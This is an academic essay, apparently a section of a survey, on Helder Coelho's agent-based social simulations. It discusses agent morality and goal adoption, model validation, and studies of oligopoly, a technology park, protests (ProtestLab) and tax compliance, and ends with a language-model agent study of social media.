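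Antunes and colleagues treat rivalry mainly as a useful drive, and remark that real people seem happy to live with the contradictions it brings. They do not address how harmful goals might spread or how a designer would remove one, though they say they want autonomy that is "enhanced – but not wildly free". The hidden restrictions are the closest thing to a safeguard in their design, but these reward or penalise behaviour, so an agent could keep a bad goal as long as the resulting behaviour was rewarded. A meta-policy could also test each new goal against the agent's values, as in the 2001 proposal, but the 2014 paper includes no such test.

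How much this matters depends on what the agent is for. Antunes and colleagues mainly want more trustworthy simulations, in which people can try out public policies before adopting them. Coelho similarly asks what part the study of desire might play in forecasting political instability. A researcher who simulates a panic or an arms race wants bad goals to spread among the agents, because they spread among people. In an agent that works on somebody's behalf, the same process would be the excess of autonomy that Antunes and Coelho warned about in 2000.

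### Moral rules and responsibility

Coelho addressed the control of agents more directly in his work on morality with Antônio Carlos da Rocha Costa and Paulo Trigo. They thought of a moral mind as having several layers, with a central decision apparatus that determines how the agent chooses. In their view, feelings and desires give rise to the agent's virtues, and moral judgement does not follow a fixed sequence of steps.

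Moral rules can enter such an agent from the society around it. Coelho writes in his 2014 essay that a moral agent has social relations and rules of behaviour to follow, and needs a form of computation that lets it behave well. In *Moral Systems of Agent Societies*, Costa says that a moral system contains norms and values about the conduct possible in a society, along with the available knowledge about them. He models its formal foundation on Hans Kelsen's theory of legal systems, and has in mind societies of agents that operate among diverse groups of people.

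The other source of an agent's goals is its character. Coelho, Costa and Trigo (2014), in *On Agent Interactions Governed by Morality*, adopt the classical view of character as a state concerned with choice, which can direct an agent's decisions. They add reputation and satisfaction as values for evaluating agents, so that popularity can be measured in more depth.

If a designer treated reputation as one more value in a weighted sum, an agent might break a promise whenever the gain in price outweighed the loss of reputation. A rule that excludes broken promises before the agent compares its options would prevent this, but it would also make the agent keep a promise that had become harmful. In *A Última Lição*, Coelho is interested in rules with exceptions. He discusses the philosopher Margaret Boden's view that people solve moral problems less by deducing answers from principles than by satisfying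 several constraints at once, sometimes with the help of analogy and learned associations. He concludes that there is still no convincing theory of morality, which leaves the designer without an agreed set of rules to program.

Coelho briefly defines morality as thinking in a social context. People think in order to act, and they think morally when they act among others and do not want to be punished for misconduct or called rude. This motive would work for an artificial agent only while others could observe its conduct and respond to it.

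Coelho wanted to build individuals that could live in society with other agents and with people, influencing them and being open to their influence, rather than keep agents simple or obedient. To be intelligent, he writes, agents must be able to evolve, gain more power in the sense of will, and take responsibility for who they are. People could then trust responsible agents with harder tasks, even on the internet, where he thinks everyone has to be wary because of social networks. He considers BDI insufficient for building such agents because it covers only practical reasoning about means and ends.

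Coelho acknowledged in 2014 that agents were still far from this. He regarded their autonomy as a fact, citing a NASA rover on Mars and military drones. But he thought they adapted poorly to their surroundings, lacked the human virtues that lead people to behave well, and ran into difficulty in applications that demanded accountability. As remedies, he suggested moral perception, the ability to correct and revise judgements, and deliberation that stays open to other people's points of view. These are aims for a designer, and Coelho does not give a procedure for a user to inspect or overrule a goal that an agent has acquired.

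Coelho returned to the subject in the Universidade de Lisboa's notice for a talk, *Anda Tudo à Volta da Inteligência* (2016). He mentioned the ethical questions that driverless cars raise about choice and decision, and the fear of drones. He also asked whether the right response to the weaknesses of science was that of Garcia de Orta, the sixteenth-century Portuguese physician who trusted his own observations over ancient texts.

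## Testing agents in simulated societies

Coelho and his colleagues tested many of their agents in simulated societies. *Modelação Computacional Baseada em Agentes* ("Agent-Based Computational Modelling"; Coelho, 2007) introduces the method with two examples. Researchers simulated the Anasazi of Long House Valley, Arizona, to study what happened to them in the fourteenth century, and the makers of *The Lord of the Rings* used similar software to fill battle scenes with artificial extras. Both groups put many differing agents in a landscape and gave them local rules. The researchers could compare their simulation with evidence about the real valley, whereas the film battles only had to convince an audience.

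### How a simulation is built

A designer sets up a simulation of this kind in five steps:

1. Create a landscape, real or imaginary, with resources and obstacles.
2. Give each agent its own attributes, such as lifespan, range of vision, food needs and storage capacity.
3. Write rules for how agents deal with their surroundings and with one another.
4. Run the program for many rounds and record what happens.
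5. Change the attributes, rules or landscape and run it again.

The designer writes rules for individual agents rather than programming the overall pattern. To study why a valley emptied, for example, a researcher would write rules for how a household finds food and when it moves, then see whether the simulated valley empties. Coelho describes this as explaining a phenomenon by growing it.

Coelho calls simulation a third way of doing science. Like deduction, it starts from explicit assumptions, but it doesn't prove theorems. It generates data from rules rather than from measurements of the world, and the researcher analyses those data by induction. Coelho claims only that simulation can help intuition, but he draws stronger conclusions from comparing a simplified model with evidence. He takes a good fit to show that the model has explanatory power, and he considers a model that doesn't fit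 unacceptable.

### What counts as a good model

How closely a model should fit depends on its purpose. In his 2014 essay, Coelho adopts three kinds of model from the sociologist Nigel Gilbert:

| Kind | Purpose | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | Demonstrate a social process without a particular case in view | How opinions change in a group | Does it lead to more specific theories that researchers can test on data? |
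| Middle-range | Describe the general character of one kind of phenomenon | Technological innovation | Does it resemble real cases qualitatively, including how they develop? |
| Facsimile | Reproduce a particular case exactly | Traffic in one city, to predict jams | Is it as realistic as the designer intended? |

Coelho also distinguishes verification, checking whether the designer built the model correctly, from validation, checking whether it is a good model for its purpose. If a programming error makes the cars in a traffic simulation ignore red lights, the model fails verification. If the cars obey the lights as intended, but the designer forgot that drivers change route to avoid jams, the model passes verification but may still fail validation.

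He suggests altering the inputs slightly to see whether the output changes a lot, repeating the run to see whether the result is typical, and removing parts of the model to see whether a simpler one does as well. A mismatch with data doesn't necessarily mean the model is bad, since the data may be corrupt or the difference may be due to chance.

### Two sellers and 26 rules

In the early 1990s, José Castro Caldas and Coelho studied an oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers. Their market had two producers and any number of consumers. They first ran it with people. Both producers cut their prices, and later the prices tended to rise until they reached an equilibrium.

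Caldas and Coelho then replaced the human producers with artificial ones. Each agent had modules for personality, agenda, action, and assimilation of information. The action module recorded the agent's price, its market share, its preferred strategy, its competitor's strategy and the direction in which profit improved. An agent could compete aggressively, or cooperate as either a leader or a follower. It chose using 26 rules, each prescribing an action under certain conditions.

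According to Coelho, the artificial producers came close to the human results. But he and Caldas judged them too rudimentary for studying oligopolies, because they could not learn and so did not adapt as the market developed. A person who finds that a rival matches every price cut may conclude that cutting prices is unprofitable. An artificial producer could respond to such a rival only if one of its 26 rules already covered the situation, and it would respond the same way every time.

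Coelho gives no figures for how close the two sets of prices were. He and Caldas did not think a similar outcome was enough. They also wanted the agents to reach it in a way that would still work when the market changed.

### Innovation in a technology park

The second study concerned Taguspark, a technology park in Oeiras, near Lisbon. Coelho recounts that sellers and buyers chose the location of its buildings by preference, without asking which places would favour innovation, and that there was almost no innovation there. Michel Schilperoord, Caldas and Coelho built a simulation called INTERSECTIONS so that the managers of such a park could test their hunches before spending money on them.

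The simulated park had 125 firms. Each was a reactive agent with a geographical location and a "kene", a string like a gene that recorded the skills and technologies the firm had accumulated. Universities, laboratories and workers also took part in the wider model of innovation. The agents interacted in two ways:

- **Innovation.** Firms updated their skills and technologies under pressure to innovate. They could pioneer, imitate, collaborate or look for partners.
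- **Sociability.** Firms met one another and formed ties, which carried trust.

Collaboration created or strengthened ties, which made further collaboration easier. The researchers tracked the changing network with a moving graph and statistics, and treated each innovation as a path through a space of possible technologies.

Coelho reports that the simulation gave a "non-trivial" view of how innovation spreads through space, including bottom-up change and the effects of chance events. It also helped with practical questions, such as the best mix of firms and institutions, and how to make very small, reactive firms proactive about innovation. He gives no measured results and does not compare the simulated firms with the later history of the real ones. INTERSECTIONS is best seen as an aid to planning, and Coelho calls it a make-believe world. The mechanisms of the park's cultural context still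 had to be worked out.

### Protesters, police and cameras

The third study, *Agent-Based modeling of protests and violent confrontation* (Lemos, Coelho and Lopes, 2014), has the fullest published design. It describes an early version of a simulation they later called ProtestLab. The model simulates a protest in front of the Portuguese parliament, where police defend a staircase 25 metres wide. The space is a grid of 150 by 37 cells, each one metre square, and each time step represents one second.

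There are three types of protester. "Hardcore" protesters seek out the police and try to occupy the staircase, "hangers-on" may join in, and "passers-by" usually keep away from trouble. Any protester can be quiet, active (shouting or waving), violent or fighting. Police agents defend the staircase and arrest violent protesters when they have enough support nearby. Four media agents, one for each Portuguese television channel, look for fights to film.

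Each agent has a "personality vector", a list of eight weights between −5 and +5. The weights express how strongly it is drawn to or repelled by violent, active and quiet protesters, police, media, the places to be occupied, obstacles and exits. Before moving, the agent gives each free cell within reach a penalty:

V = Σ wᵢ × (change in total distance to features of type i) ÷ Σ |wᵢ|

The agent moves to the cell with the lowest penalty nine times out of ten. Otherwise it moves to a random free cell, which represents an error of judgement.

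In an invented example, a hardcore protester has a weight of +3 for violent protesters and −2 for police, and ignores everything else. Moving to one cell would bring it a metre closer to both a violent protester and a police officer, for a penalty of (−3 + 2) ÷ 5 = −0.2. Moving to another would keep it at the same distance from the protester but take it a metre further from the officer, for a penalty of −2 ÷ 5 = −0.4. It chooses the lower penalty and retreats. But rules about context can change the weights, so if violent protesters outnumber the police nearby, the weight for police might become +2. The penalties are then −1 and +0.4, and the protester advances.

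A different rule, adapted from Joshua Epstein's model of civil violence, determines when a protester becomes active:

H × (1 − L) − R × P > T

H is the hardship the protester feels and L is the legitimacy it sees in the government, so the first term measures grievance. R is its aversion to risk, P is its estimate of the chance of arrest, and T is a fixed threshold. The conditions for turning violent are stricter. P depends on the number of police in view relative to active and violent protesters, so each protester who becomes active lowers P for the others.

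Small changes in legitimacy can therefore matter. Suppose a protester has H = 0.8, R = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.1 (again, invented numbers). If legitimacy is 0.82, the protester becomes active when it puts the chance of arrest below about 9%. If legitimacy falls to 0.79, that limit rises to about 14%.

### What happened on the staircase

Lemos and his colleagues compared five conditions. The reference run had 125 police, 100 hardcore protesters, 800 hangers-on and 300 passers-by, with the hardcore protesters in front. After 300 steps, or five simulated minutes, the police had made 76 arrests and the media had taken 76 pictures. When the researchers swapped the numbers of hangers-on and passers-by, the police made 54 arrests and far fewer protesters broke through the police perimeter. When they placed the protesters at random, or halved the numbers of protesters and police, quiet and active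 protesters blocked the violent ones at first.

In the fifth condition, the researchers lowered legitimacy from 0.82 to 0.79. Fights came in bursts, with at most 11 protesters fighting at once. Of the 100 hardcore protesters, 99 became violent, but only 39 of the 800 hangers-on did. Violence did not spread to most of the crowd in any condition.

In their simulation, Lemos and colleagues recognised several patterns from real protests. Violent protesters gathered in clusters, a line of confrontation moved back and forth, and protesters collected around the cameras. Unrealistically, quiet and active protesters also wandered through the police perimeter, because the police hardly responded to them.

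The containment of violence is weaker evidence than the moving line of confrontation, because the designers partly built it in. They gave the hardcore protesters the greatest propensity for violence and instructed passers-by to avoid it. The agents also move partly at random, but the designers report only one set of figures for each condition. Without repeated runs, a reader can't tell how much of the difference between 76 and 54 arrests is due to chance.

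At this stage, the researchers had used videos of protests only as a qualitative guide to the weights and rules, and had yet to fit the agents to data. Coelho describes how they did so for ProtestLab. They varied attributes such as the range of vision and the personality weights to see which mattered, and drew on protest videos, indicators of social conflict and questionnaires filled in by demonstrators in Lisbon. They also divided the police into defensive, offensive, command and multi-role types. The questionnaires are especially useful because they provide evidence about the protesters' motives, whereas videos show only behaviour. But if researchers use the same videos to set the weights and to judge the result, a match between the simulation and the videos is weaker evidence that the model is accurate.

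### Negotiating for a flight

Coelho also worked on negotiation and electricity markets with Fernando Lopes and Paulo Trigo. In such settings an agent has to consider what others want before it can make an offer. *Agent-Based Social Simulation with Coalitions in Social Reasoning* (David, Sichman and Coelho, 2001) gives the example of an airline that wants to offer a route from Paris to Sydney but needs other carriers for the stages from Lisbon to Macau, Macau to Hong Kong and Hong Kong to Sydney. The carrier for the first two of these stages wants a route from Lisbon to Moscow and needs the first airline's flight from Paris to Moscow, so they can trade. The carrier for the last stage needs nothing the first airline has. In the paper's experiments, different dependence structures produced different patterns of proposals. Agents could also rank the proposals by how much each side depended on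 the other or by costs and benefits, and it was not always clear which criterion should come first.

### When a richer mind earns its cost

Unlike ProtestLab's agents, these airlines reason about one another's goals. The contrast recurs in Coelho's work. In his 2014 essay, he writes that reactive agents with "zero cognition" give satisfactory results for social and political problems. Yet his papers on values and mimetic desire argue for agents with richer motives. In his 2007 lecture slides, he holds that an intelligent agent must be proactive as well as reactive, with some representation of the future. His article of the same year argues that agents with varied forms of rationality can give a more realistic picture of what motivates people.

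That article's main example is tax. To use invented figures, suppose someone owes 1,000 euros, faces a 2% chance of an audit, and would have to pay the tax plus a fine of 1,000 euros if caught. Evasion has an expected cost of 40 euros, so an agent that only minimises its expected cost will evade. Real audit rates and fines are also low, as Coelho notes, but many people always pay in full. Such an agent cannot reproduce this behaviour, whatever rules govern its surroundings.

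Luís Antunes led a project that began with such calculating taxpayers and added features in stages: individual character, adaptation, social contact and finally differences across society. The experiments ran 500 agents on a 100-by-100 grid for 200 or 2,000 rounds. Coelho reports that imitation and bribery could multiply their effects on overall compliance, and that individual differences made the simulation more realistic. He gives no figures for what each stage added. The staged design is still right for this question, because a researcher can run the same society with and without each part of the mind.

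None of the three earlier studies made that comparison, so they can only suggest an answer. ProtestLab covers a few minutes in which people respond mainly to what they can see, and its reactive agents produced recognisable crowds. Coelho points out that the agents' simplicity made it easier to set the parameters and validate the model, and that the model ran on small computers. Even so, the early version's five agent types needed 40 default weights in total, not counting rules about context. Adding beliefs, plans and desires would have multiplied the quantities to estimate from videos and questionnaires.

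In the oligopoly, a seller had enough time to discover how its rival behaved, and fixed rules were inadequate. This is a reason to give agents the ability to learn, though not necessarily values or desires. A reactive seller that adjusted the strength of its 26 rules after each round might have been enough. The technology park is an intermediate case. Its firms accumulated skills and ties, but the managers wanted to know how a small firm might become proactive. A purely reactive agent can represent that change only if the designer supplies new rules for it.

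ProtestLab's agents also do more than the label "reactive" suggests. They weigh several attractions and dangers at once, much as an agent in the BVG architecture weighs several values, and they change the weights with the context. They lack memory, so a protester cannot regret a charge and behave differently the next time. This hardly matters over a few minutes, but it would over months of protest. Lemos's doctoral thesis, *On Agent-Based Modelling of Large Scale Conflict Against a Central Authority* (2016), which Coelho co-supervised, dealt with the longer period by extending Epstein's model. Lemos let protest affect the government's legitimacy, and let fear vanish once deterrence became weak enough relative to the group's support. He compared the results with statistics on events in the Arab Spring.

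Coelho's 2014 claim is therefore reasonable for brief events in which visible circumstances drive behaviour, but too broad for social and political problems in general. Giving agents richer minds is worth the added complexity when people's reasons for acting change during the period studied, or when, as with tax, simpler agents get the basic behaviour wrong.

### The right pattern for the wrong reason

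A simulation can also match the data through a mechanism unrelated to the real one, since many sets of rules can lead to the same result. The artificial sellers' prices resembled the human prices, for example, but the people may have raised theirs for quite different reasons.

Epstein gave an influential defence of simulation, which he called generative social science. He argued that if a program's rules are sufficient to generate a phenomenon, running the program amounts to deducing the phenomenon from the rules, which are then a candidate explanation. David, Sichman and Coelho (2005), in *The Logic of the Method of Agent-Based Simulation in the Social Sciences*, reject this view as a logical misunderstanding. They argue that a program run supports two kinds of claim, which need different kinds of verification.

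Their clearest example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which coloured counters move around a grid if too few of their neighbours share their colour. The grid separates into areas of a single colour when the share of like-coloured neighbours that counters require exceeds a critical value, which is below one half. Anyone can check this result by running the program, a process David and colleagues call "empirical verification". A researcher may then conclude that even a mild preference for neighbours of the same race can segregate a city. This claim is about people, but nothing in the program makes a counter represent a family or a colour represent a race. The researcher intends that meaning, and other observers may accept or reject it. David and colleagues call the process of settling whether to accept it "intentional verification".

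A simulation's code can be far removed from what it is meant to represent. In Robert Axelrod's model of how culture spreads, an agent's culture is a list of five digits, and agents with similar lists are more likely to interact and copy a digit. Someone who watched the program without Axelrod's description could work out this rule for the numbers but would have no reason to mention culture. Similarly, in ProtestLab, "violent" is only a state in the program until somebody connects it with how people behave in the street.

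David and colleagues conclude that a program can be a sufficient explanation only for a limited community of observers who accept its intended meaning. They recommend involving people with a stake in a simulation, and want researchers to stop claiming that simulation is more objective than other social science methods. Coelho did not hold these views consistently, because his 2014 essay repeats Epstein's view that generative explanation is deductive.

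This reply explains why a matching pattern cannot prove that the mechanism is right, which is a large concession to the objection. Agreement among observers cannot prove it either, since a whole community may share a mistaken interpretation. Researchers can narrow the possibilities by testing the rules separately from the results. The Lisbon questionnaires could do this for ProtestLab if they showed that demonstrators weigh grievance against the risk of arrest roughly as the threshold rule assumes. Researchers could also look for a situation in which two rival mechanisms predict different outcomes. In the oligopoly, a sudden change in one seller's strategy would distinguish sellers that learn from sellers with fixed rules.

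### Language models as the agents

Researchers now also use language models as the agents, so they do not have to write the rules of behaviour by hand. In *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg put such agents on a simple artificial platform where they could post, repost and follow one another. The agents formed partisan echo chambers, a small elite gained most of the influence, and polarised voices received extra attention. The researchers then tested six proposed remedies, including chronological feeds, which brought modest improvements at best and sometimes made outcomes worse.

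They validated the simulation by its resemblance to problems that other researchers had documented on real platforms, rather than by matching measurements from a particular platform. That meets Coelho's test for a middle-range model, but it doesn't show whether the agents repost for the same reasons people do. This is harder to investigate than it was for Caldas and Coelho, who could read all 26 of their agents' rules.
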